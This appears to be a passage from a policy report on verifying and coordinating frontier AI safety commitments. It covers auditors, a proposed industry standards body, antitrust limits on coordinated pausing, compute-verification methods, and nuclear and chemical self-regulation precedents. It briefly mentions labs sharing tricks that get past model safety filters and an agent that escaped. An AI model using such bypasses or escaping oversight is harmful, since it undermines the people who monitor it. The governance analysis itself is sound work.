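On 3 December all six companies met the administration's AI task force and accepted deadlines. Besides hiring an auditor by 31 December, each company is to form its internal team and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, according to CNA, the companies are to have minimum standards for the controls and will "aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance. The auditors are due a month before the standards they will presumably audit against. If companies ask their new auditors to help write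 those standards, the auditors will later be judging their own work.

The deadlines make the Accord easier to check, since anyone can see in January whether a company has named an auditor. They don't settle access, publication or penalties. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*, the companies stressed the need for standards on auditing internal controls and agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum.

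Governments may settle some of these questions first. The Accord states that it may make sense to turn its steps into law as the technology develops. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require independent audits, but none had become law by late November, according to Tam in *United States*. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. California has passed laws creating a process to validate AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

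### From Hassabis's proposal to the Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning an industry standards body that would be more ambitious than the Accord. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who called on 14 July for a US-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, it would test frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the models became too dangerous.

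In Hassabis's version, the government would oversee the body, and independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would staff it, Scripps News reports. Industry would provide most of the money. Hassabis argued that the body would need substantial funding to attract the best technical staff and pay for the computing power that large-scale testing requires, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

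The administration seemed interested at first. Scripps News cites a July Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was considering a similar agency for AI, which would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved.

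The three companies went ahead without government oversight. The working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. 李's summary of The Information's reporting lists four planned tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- writing rules on how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how companies should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made
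- certifying independent auditors

The power to coordinate a slowdown, the boldest part of Hassabis's proposal, isn't on the list.

### What FINRA can do that SAFA might not

FINRA is a private, nonprofit corporation, but federal law gives it much of its power. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, almost every brokerage that deals with the public has to belong to it, so a firm that FINRA expels loses its business. The table compares FINRA's powers with what the press has reported about SAFA.

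| Power | FINRA | SAFA |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Reviews a firm's finances, business plan and supervision of staff before letting it join | Membership rules undecided. No law would make developers join |
| Rules | Writes rules for members, most of which need SEC approval after public comment | Would write standards for testing, incident reports and auditors, with no government approval |
| Examination | Examines firms regularly and for cause, and can demand records and testimony | Would certify auditors. The founders haven't decided whether it would test models itself |
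| Discipline | Can fine, suspend or expel a firm and bar individuals from the industry | Not set out |
| Appeal | A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court | None reported |
| Oversight | The SEC inspects FINRA and can discipline it | None |

FINRA can expel a brokerage under suspicion for refusing to hand over records. The reports on SAFA mention no comparable power, and *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that SAFA's enforcement powers have not been set out. Even if SAFA's rules allowed expulsion, an expelled developer could go on training and selling models. Expulsion would hurt much more if big customers, insurers or government agencies bought only from members. Nuclear power operators inspect one another without being able to impose fines, so SAFA may be able to work without formal sanctions.

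SAFA's most useful function might be certifying auditors. If the Accord's signatories had to choose from a certified list, they could no longer hire whichever auditor was most lenient. Certification could also save an evaluator from having to prove itself again at each company.

The danger is that the audited companies would control the body that certifies their auditors. An auditor that angered one founding company might worry about losing its certificate, and with it the business of all three.

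According to 李, the candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both are well qualified, but Barnes would be advising a body that might certify her own organisation, and Christiano one that would write rules for OpenAI. Excluding everyone with such ties might make it hard to find anyone competent, because the field is so small, but it would help if advisers stayed out of decisions about organisations they work for.

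CAISI already tests some frontier models, and the founders disagree about how much testing SAFA should add. Some members of the working group think CAISI lacks the resources for increasingly complex tests and want SAFA to run more of its own. That could provide badly needed capacity, but the public would probably trust a government tester's results more because the developers don't fund it.

### The position in December 2026

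As of early December, SAFA does not appear to exist. In late September the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 and were still discussing candidates for chief executive. A news aggregator's claim that the body launched in early October is hard to reconcile with this timetable, and later press coverage doesn't support it.

The statement of 3 December also points to the Frontier Model Forum, not SAFA, as the place where signatories will coordinate. This isn't conclusive, because Meta was unlikely to agree to work through a body whose creation it opposed. But for now, coordination will take place through the older and weaker organisation.

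### The Frontier Model Forum's weaker arrangement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum in 2023, just after the Biden White House obtained an earlier set of voluntary safety promises. Its aims included safety research, best practices and information-sharing with governments, researchers and the public, according to Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*. Amazon and Meta joined later.

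In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its member firms had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm. For example, if one member discovers a trick that gets past its model's safety filters, it can warn the others, who can then test their own models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share similar information about distillation by Chinese competitors.

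Companies have good reason to share this sort of information, because they face a common attacker and lose little by warning each other. A safety agreement also depends on information that a member would rather hide, such as a failed test or an agent that escaped. Under the Forum's agreement, as publicly described, members have a channel for sharing information, but nobody can inspect a member to check whether it has told the others everything.

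The Forum could still be a useful place to agree on what auditors should see and publish, since it already has staff, members and experience of handling sensitive information. But a former participant in the Forum's work, quoted by 李, doubts that creating such organisations solves the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes create them to answer public worry about risk. SAFA will be open to the same suspicion until it can show that it can make members do things they don't want to do.

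### Whether joint safety work needs an antitrust exemption

American antitrust law forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Some agreements are illegal per se, and courts judge most others by weighing their harm to competition against their benefits. The legal risk therefore depends largely on what the developers agree to do. Sharing a software vulnerability carries little risk, jointly deciding to delay new models carries a high risk, and common tests and standards for auditors fall somewhere between. Even the Accord's promise of regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns, according to Crowell & Moring.

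Amodei argues that developers need a narrow waiver to discuss pace safely. The consumers' lawsuit over an alleged pact to slow AI gives his argument some support. In July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a narrower bill that would exempt AI developers when they share information about threats, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. As Mills describes it, the exemption would protect the cooperation that least needs protection and wouldn't cover an agreement on pace.

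Current and former enforcers mostly think an antitrust exemption is unnecessary. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects their replies. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning an attempt to exclude competitors. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, offered to meet with any frontier developer that has a concern. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption a ruse. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid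 Antitrust Debate*).

Developers can already use the Justice Department's business review process to ask whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement. In 2014 the department and the FTC published a joint statement that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq considers this a useful model for AI, but warns that it doesn't necessarily resolve concerns about coordination on pace, output, abilities or release dates. A favourable review wouldn't stop a private plaintiff from suing.

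The enforcers and Amodei are partly talking about different things. A shared evaluator, common tests and a duty to report incidents can probably go ahead under existing law, particularly if the evaluator tells members only whether a promise has been kept and not what their rivals are building. An agreement that everyone will stop when one model fails a test is much riskier. Developers could reduce the risk by each promising to pause only their own model if it fails, but this gives up most of the benefit of waiting together. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) debate raises the difficult question of how the law should treat competitors who agree that safety requires slowing or coordinating the release of new abilities.

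SAFA's founders also gave up some legal protection when they went ahead without the government. Courts have held that securities industry conduct can be exempt from antitrust law where the SEC actively supervises it. Without that supervision, a self-regulator can lose an antitrust case. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange for having its members cut off the private telephone lines of outside brokers without giving those brokers a hearing. SAFA might face a similar claim if it refused to certify a smaller developer's auditor without explaining why.

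### Cohere's charge of a cartel

In September, Aidan Gomez of Cohere accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, and in November Cohere signed the Paris call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CNA, his complaint is about who writes the rules, who has a say in them and whose interests they serve.

Rules can shut out small firms even if nobody intends them to. If SAFA required a month of testing by a certified auditor before each release, the cost would be trivial for Google but might take up much of a small developer's budget. Business customers would soon ask for the certificate, and a firm without one would lose sales even though no law required it. Developers that publish their model weights might also be unable to meet a standard written for companies that sell access through an API, because they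 can't monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

The three companies don't seem to have answered Gomez directly, but some of their proposals partly do so. Hassabis wanted open-source representatives on the body's staff. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic has drafted a bill that would build on a framework covering only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. 李 reports that SAFA's first round of assessments probably won't include Meta or many open-source developers.

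Exemptions like this address the complaint about cost but not the one about who writes the rules. A developer left out of the first round could fall under SAFA's standards once its models become capable enough, after its largest competitors have written them. The worry behind the word "cartel" is reasonable, though the word is too strong for a plan that, as far as anyone has reported, doesn't fix prices or limit output. The founders could deal with much of that worry by giving smaller developers votes on the standards and a right to appeal to someone outside the industry. FINRA's members help choose some of its governors and can appeal to the SEC, but nothing reported so far indicates that SAFA would offer Cohere a similar vote or right of appeal.

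## Proposals for checking a shared limit on AI training

A promise to slow AI training or cap its size needs stricter checks than a promise to test models. If a developer skips a test, an evaluator can usually run it later on the same model. But a developer that secretly trains past an agreed limit gets a better model immediately, and may keep the advantage even if the others find out. It can also hide the breach, because the machines in a data centre look the same whatever they are computing. The other members need proof that no such training took place, which is harder to provide than a test result.

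### Why developers won't promise to slow down alone

The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", signed by AI company employees, calls for the tools for a slowdown, not an immediate slowdown. It says each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". thezvi reproduces an early count of 546 signatures from Anthropic (roughly 10% of staff), 350 from OpenAI (roughly 3%) and 199 from Google (roughly 2%). The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, who would have to carry out a slowdown. xAI was notably absent.

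Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the developers' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing even if the other waits. If that is right, a developer will wait only if it believes its rivals are waiting and also expects them to catch it if it races.

The employees had already asked the government for help. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the developers to pace AI development together, in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026).

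Anthropic's safety policy has made its commitments depend partly on what rivals do. In 2023 the company committed to pausing development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this promise always had an escape clause. In its later form, the clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

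In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the general commitment. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company promises to delay "highly capable" models in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
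- Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise covers a close race in which one rival is careless, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most. In April the company added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and that wording remains in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026).

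Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, but came to think that an honest policy was better than a commitment Anthropic wouldn't keep. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

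The new policy gives Anthropic a reason to want verification. The company admits that it will often not know enough to tell which situation it is in. An evaluator who could confirm that every rival had contained the risk would supply the evidence that the second promise requires. But Anthropic would still decide for itself whether that evidence was "strong", and a joint agreement would need to give that decision to someone else.

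### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a scheme that would remove some of this discretion, because a failed test triggers a pause in work on similar models at every participating developer. During the pause, the developer whose model failed contains it, investigates the failure and adds safeguards.

During a pause, developers would also stop releasing similar models and publishing related research, and they would restrict access to similar models already on the market. They can't restrict access to a model once they have published its weights, so Alaga and Schuett want participants not to publish the weights of frontier models.

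The scheme has four versions, which differ mainly in who is in charge.

| Version | Who tests | Who checks that developers pause | Who tells the others | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outsiders or both | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and public pressure | Developers publish their results | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developer whose model failed | The developers together |
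| Common auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | A regulator | A regulator |

Alaga and Schuett think a common auditor is close to the best compromise between what would benefit society and what developers might accept. Each developer signs a contract that lets the same auditor test all of the developer's frontier models and tell the other developers if one fails. Each developer also promises to pause when the auditor reports that any developer's model has failed, and to resume only with the auditor's permission.

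METR's spring pilot already involved four developers and one evaluator. To turn it into this scheme, the companies would have to let METR warn their rivals and tell them when to pause. That is a big step, since a pause could cost a developer billions of dollars. Alaga and Schuett expect developers to accept only if they trust the auditor, the tests are objective enough and their main competitors join too.

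Developers could each hire a different auditor, which would give them more choice but require the auditors to agree on what counts as a failure across different tests. A developer that had fallen behind might also welcome a pause as a chance to catch up, and a single auditor using one set of tests would make it harder for that developer to bring one about.

Alaga and Schuett also suggest that working through a third party may avoid some antitrust problems, though they stress that they aren't antitrust experts. This may be optimistic, because American courts can treat matching contracts with a common intermediary as an agreement among the competitors.

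A bigger difficulty is deciding when a model has failed. Alaga and Schuett leave the threshold open, along with the question of which models count as "similar". Anthropic has since found such thresholds hard to set. In its announcement of the February policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such trials end. An auditor with the same evidence might never feel sure enough to stop four companies. The contracts could count an unclear result as a failure, though developers would then face more false alarms.

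The auditor also can't test a model that nobody has told it about. To find one, it would have to know how the developers were using their computers.

### Counting chips and inspecting sites

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Inspectors can count these chips, and a limit on computing is easier to define than a limit on danger. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that governments have often used 10<sup>26</sup> operations as the point at which a training run deserves extra scrutiny.

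The amount of computing used in training is only a rough guide to risk. Better methods let developers train more capable models with the same amount of computing, so members would have to lower the limit over time. A limit on large runs also wouldn't stop a developer from improving its methods in small experiments.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into two tasks. The verifier has to confirm that the computing a developer declares was what the developer claims, and that the developer did no undeclared large-scale computing, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one.

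The simplest method is for developers to declare their chips and let inspectors count them and install cameras to make sure that none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says this could start immediately if the inspectors were allowed in. The method proves where the declared chips are and shows the size of each site, but it reveals very little about the work done there.

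The main weakness of counting chips is that even a full count doesn't show whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Belfield describes a partial remedy in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't reply in time may be busy with an unreported training run, but the auditor learns only whether the chip is in use.

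Inspectors also can't count chips they don't know about. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. They expect developers to get better at spreading one training run over many sites, so a breach might not need a single large building. The supply chain is easier to watch, because only one to three companies do the work at many of its steps, according to Belfield.

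### Hardware that monitors the chips

The verifier could learn what the chips are doing by attaching monitoring devices to them. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose hardware built only for this purpose. Baker and colleagues describe two kinds of device. One intercepts data sent between chips and compares it with the declared work. The other estimates how much computing took place from a physical measurement, such as power use. Security features inside the chips could also record the chips' activity.

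Such hardware could prove that a set of chips ran the declared job and nothing else. A device that reads the traffic between chips handles some of the developer's most valuable secrets, but ideally it would reveal to the verifier only whether the work matched the declaration.

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that nobody could yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but that five years of serious effort would make this possible. Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic about one design, a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and can inspect its memory. They thought engineers could develop and test it in under two years, then fit it to existing chips.

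The main weakness is that both sides have to trust the device. The developer worries that it leaks secrets, and the verifier worries that the developer has found a way to fool it. Baker and colleagues expect that people will be able to get around such hardware until researchers make substantial progress. If the hardware can limit what the chips do, they also want several parties to approve any enforcement action, because anyone who controlled the hardware alone would have great power over the developer.

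Limiting the connections between chips is a cruder method that might be enough for some of them. Chips that train a model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that run a model for customers need to send out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest wiring chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could still serve customers but couldn't usefully join a large training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would have to check the wiring but wouldn't need to see any code.

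### Re-running samples in a trusted data centre

A verifier can also check a training run by repeating small parts of it in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak what they bring there. Scher and Thiergart outline this basic method, as do Baker and colleagues. The example below uses invented numbers and fills in some details.

Suppose an agreement limits each training run to 12 million chip-hours. (A real limit would probably count operations, since newer chips perform more per hour.) A developer with 20,000 chips declares a run that uses 8,000 of them for 50 days, or 9.6 million chip-hours.

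1. The developer saves a checkpoint every hour. It immediately sends the verifier a digital fingerprint of the checkpoint and of the code and data used in that hour. A fingerprint is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and the verifier can't reconstruct the file from it.
2. After the run, the verifier picks 20 of the 1,200 hours at random. The developer brings the files for those hours to the trusted data centre, which confirms that they match the fingerprints.
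3. The chips there start from the checkpoint at the beginning of each chosen hour and repeat the training. If the developer was honest, they should arrive at very nearly the next checkpoint. This takes 160,000 chip-hours, less than 2% of the original run, so 1,000 chips can finish in a week.
4. The verifier learns only whether the results match, and the data centre erases the files.

If a tenth of the hourly records are false, 20 random checks have about an 88% chance of finding at least one, and 44 checks have a 99% chance. If only one record in a hundred is false, 20 checks will probably miss it, but so few false records can't hide much training.

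The verifier also has to account for the other 12,000 chips. All 20,000 chips provide 24 million chip-hours in 50 days. Besides the training run, the developer declares 13.4 million chip-hours for serving customers and says that the remaining million went unused. To push the run past the limit, the developer would have needed another 2.4 million. Even if it had secretly used the idle million, it would have had to disguise 1.4 million chip-hours of training as customer work, about a tenth of the customer work it declared. The verifier can look for a lie of this size by re-running samples of the customer work as well. The accounting has to continue after the 50 days, or the developer could resume the run later.

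Together, the samples and the accounts show that the declared work was genuine and that the known chips had too little time left to breach the limit. They do not cover chips the developer never declared.

The method has weaknesses even for declared chips. A developer could describe a job truthfully but overstate the chip-hours it took, then use the difference for secret training. To catch this, the verifier needs a good estimate of how many chip-hours the job should have taken. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with detecting code and data designed to pass a partial re-run. Chips also don't always produce exactly the same result twice, so the verifier must accept small differences without leaving room for a forgery.

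The trusted data centre may be the hardest part. Re-running only 20 hours of training hardly reduces the damage from a leak, because a thief needs only one checkpoint. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and want work on it to start early. Harack and colleagues propose using such a data centre alongside their monitoring hardware, and think a combined system is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

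Members could also use the data centre to test finished models. Some chips already offer *confidential computing*, which can restrict the chips to running code both sides have approved and hide each side's material from the other. OpenAI could then run its private tests on an unreleased Anthropic model without seeing the model's weights, and Anthropic wouldn't see the tests. The fingerprints would confirm that this was the model Anthropic had trained. This arrangement would remove much of the objection to having rivals test models, though the model's answers could still reveal something about it. According to Scher and Thiergart, existing chips may not be secure enough to keep out a hostile state.

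### What companies could use

Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues, and Harack and colleagues all design their checks mainly for governments, which might use armies and intelligence agencies to help them cheat. A company has fewer ways to hide a training run. Scher and Thiergart think many of their methods would also work for regulating companies, and they call for more research on less capable cheaters.

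Companies that rent their chips from a cloud provider have an advantage that states lack, because the provider has to know how many chips they used, and for how long, to bill them. An auditor could compare the bills with the developer's declaration without seeing any code or data. This would give the auditor a record that the developer doesn't control and would need no new technology, but it wouldn't prove what the chips computed.

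For an auditor to check the use of rented chips, each developer would have to list all its cloud providers and let them disclose its usage. A dishonest developer could leave one out or rent chips through another company. If the biggest providers agreed to report every very large job to the auditor, the developer would have to hide an oversized run among smaller jobs. Belfield's proposals for regulation include similar reports to the government on large cloud jobs. Some providers, such as Google, also compete with their customers in AI, so the usage records should go to the auditor and not to the provider's AI researchers.

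Re-running samples could suit companies too. Rival states might struggle to agree on a location for a trusted data centre, but American developers already share a legal system and could sue an auditor that leaked their secrets. An agreement that included Chinese developers would lose much of this advantage. American developers could start with one small facility and a few samples from each large training run.

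Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as the check closest to being ready, and interviews with staff would also need little preparation. Both should work at a company, where a large secret training run would need the cooperation of many people who can quit and join a rival. But whistleblowers need protection from dismissal, and the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in October shows why a company's own assurance may not be enough. Baker and colleagues also include spying by national intelligence agencies, which has no lawful equivalent between companies.

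A developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider whose records an auditor could check against its claims. The auditor would need to inspect the sites, count the chips and install its own power meters, while a competitor that rents all its computing might only have to hand over its bills. The owner may object to the extra intrusion, but without it the other developers would have to trust its account of how it used its chips.

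## Mutual inspection among nuclear power operators

The companies that run America's nuclear power plants have sent staff to inspect one another's sites since the early 1980s through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit they founded in December 1979. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied whether oil companies could copy INPO, and described it in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its 2011 report. INPO is a useful precedent for AI developers because it shows that companies can accept deep inspection by their peers for decades.

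Earlier in 1979, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had partly melted. The president's commission on the accident called for strict federal standards, but it also told the industry to police itself. The utilities had a strong reason to do so, because the public and the government would not tolerate many more accidents, and one careless operator could close everyone's plants. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the main history of INPO, describes how this shared threat united utilities that had each behaved like an "island unto itself".

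### How an inspection works

INPO inspects every site about once every two years. In 2011, 26 utilities ran 66 sites with 104 reactors. Each inspection team has about 20 people. Roughly a third are permanent INPO inspectors, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection.

The team spends two weeks studying data the plant sent ahead and two weeks on site. It then spends a week writing its report and perhaps another reviewing it with INPO's president. On site, inspectors look at operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, chemistry and training, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). They also judge things that no single department controls, such as whether staff put safety first. They watch operators work in a control-room simulator and, where possible, watch a real startup or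 shutdown.

INPO discourages inspectors from merely working through a checklist. They compare the plant with standards that INPO and the industry wrote together, which often exceed federal requirements. Their report lists strengths and weaknesses, the utility adds how it will address the weaknesses, and the next team checks whether it did.

At a final meeting, INPO tells the utility's chief executive the plant's grade, from 1 (excellent) to 5 (margin of safety substantially reduced). Inspectors also share impressions that they leave out of the written report. In January 1985, for example, INPO told one utility that its managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work.

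INPO and the utility keep the report confidential. If a finding could help other plants, INPO posts it on a private website without naming the plant. INPO publishes none of its plant reports, so unlike the AI evaluators described earlier, it doesn't have to negotiate over what the public may read. Utilities can therefore admit faults to INPO without public embarrassment, but outsiders can't judge whether INPO is strict.

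These details date from 2007 and 2011, and some may have changed. According to Utilities Service Alliance (2019), INPO was testing a revised inspection by January 2019.

### Grades, peers and insurance premiums

INPO keeps its grades secret from the public but shares them among the utilities. Every year, usually in November, its president meets privately with the utilities' chief executives and tells them the grade of every site. *Changing Business as Usual* reports that about 40% of sites got a 1, 40 to 50% got a 2, and 10 to 15% got a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. At a larger dinner, INPO named and congratulated only the plants with a 1.

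One chief executive said the meeting gets "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". Other executives may offer to lend that plant some of their staff. Members of a joint AI safety agreement could learn about one another in the same way.

Poor grades also cost utilities money, because sites with top grades pay lower insurance premiums. Utilities buy insurance for damage to their own plants, decontamination and lost power from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer whose customers own it and share its losses. The insurer's staff can read the grades at INPO's office but can't take copies.

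A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer how it would get equally good oversight. No utility has ever tried this, and the insurer's board would quickly discuss cancelling the cover of one that did. INPO can also suspend a member that ignores its advice, after first taking the matter to the member's chief executive and then to its board. Suspension is a serious threat because a suspended utility might have trouble getting insurance. INPO wrote in 2007 that it had never needed to suspend anyone.

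### Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known use of its influence was at Peach Bottom, a plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote a long confidential letter about the plant to a committee of the company's board. Austin (1988) forwarded it on the company's behalf to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

Pate's letter shows how slowly peer pressure can work. In December 1984, INPO found that Peach Bottom's performance was declining and told the company's two top executives. It brought the next inspection forward, and in January 1986 it told them that the plant was in the lowest category, 5. *Changing Business as Usual* says that a 5 triggers a shutdown, but the plant kept running. After another early inspection that autumn, INPO gave it a better grade, 4. On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because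 of reports that operators were sleeping on shift.

*Changing Business as Usual* credits INPO's concerns with prompting that order. Pate instead credited six engineers whom the company had hired from General Electric to make the operators more professional. He said they reported the operators' conduct to management and, when that failed, went to the NRC. Pate's version is more believable because he had good reason to claim the credit for INPO but didn't.

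INPO did not learn how bad things were until December 1987. The company had interviewed its staff and at first refused to show INPO the records. Pate insisted a safety organisation had "an inherent right to know the relevant facts", and the company let one INPO manager read them at its headquarters. Witnesses described operators playing video games and, on one occasion, everyone in a control room being asleep. Inspectors who arrive on an agreed date are unlikely to see such behaviour. The six engineers could see it because they worked on shift with the operators, but Pate thought the operators resented them as outsiders and probably behaved worse as a result.

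INPO was much more forceful once the plant had closed. In August 1987 Pate told the board's committee that the company's recovery plan might satisfy the NRC, but the improvements probably wouldn't last because the company's approach to running its plants hadn't changed. In September INPO rated Peach Bottom 5 again. In his January letter, Pate pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters seemed to have been held to account. He urged the board to hire enough outsiders to change the company's culture. He also asked the company to give copies of the letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC.

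Several top executives eventually lost their jobs. INPO couldn't dismiss them, but it could tell the board exactly what they had done wrong and make sure the insurer and the regulator knew too. The NRC also decided to impose civil penalties on the company and some of its employees, and defended that decision in a letter to a Pennsylvania official (NRC, 1988).

### What INPO has achieved

Nuclear plants have become much safer and more reliable since INPO began. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have at constant full power and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median had risen above 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' total radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen by a factor of seven.

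These figures come from INPO, and they don't show how much of the improvement was due to its inspections. Every US nuclear plant operator has belonged to INPO from the beginning, so there are no American non-members for comparison. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from NEI, the industry's trade association, credits the later gains to the utilities, INPO, the NRC and a change in how the NRC regulates. No independent study seems to have separated these causes. Utilities also had a commercial reason to follow much of INPO's advice, since a plant that avoids emergency shutdowns sells more electricity.

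Rees considers INPO a surprising success, but the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, has accused both INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants with too little rigour. It has also questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it. INPO has missed problems or failed to get them fixed. In 2002, after two decades of inspections, it warned every plant about damage to the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse in Ohio, which a poor safety culture had helped cause.

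### Responsible Care

The chemical industry offers a better statistical test of self-regulation, because many firms stayed outside its programme. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The main US trade association responded in 1989 by requiring its members to join a programme called Responsible Care.

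Members agreed to follow more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and graded their own progress each year. No outsider had to check the grades. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently broke the rules, but in the first decade it never did.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members of the programme with other chemical firms. They used the emissions that factories must report to the government, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. The sample included 130 members in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

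Members polluted more than similar firms when the programme started. After that, non-members cut their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members sped up by only about 2 points. Members also improved more slowly relative to comparable facilities, by about a tenth of the usual variation between firms.

When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, the first gap remained but the second was no longer statistically significant. That stricter test of the second gap depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, and more confident that it did not make members improve faster than non-members. Their models explain only a small part of why some firms improved more than others, and members may have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members.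 The study also didn't measure accidents, which the programme was meant to prevent. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, so members were improving.

King and Lenox suspect that some firms joined because membership made them look responsible. If good and bad firms carry the same label, outsiders find it harder to tell them apart, and bad firms face less pressure to change. The White House Accord could have the same effect, since it doesn't specify what an auditor must see.

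*Changing Business as Usual* views Responsible Care more favorably, citing research that found executives from leading firms pressured lagging firms at industry meetings. They probably did, but they had to rely on the lagging firms' own reports. By contrast, the chief executives of INPO's member companies see a grade from a team that has spent two weeks at the plant.

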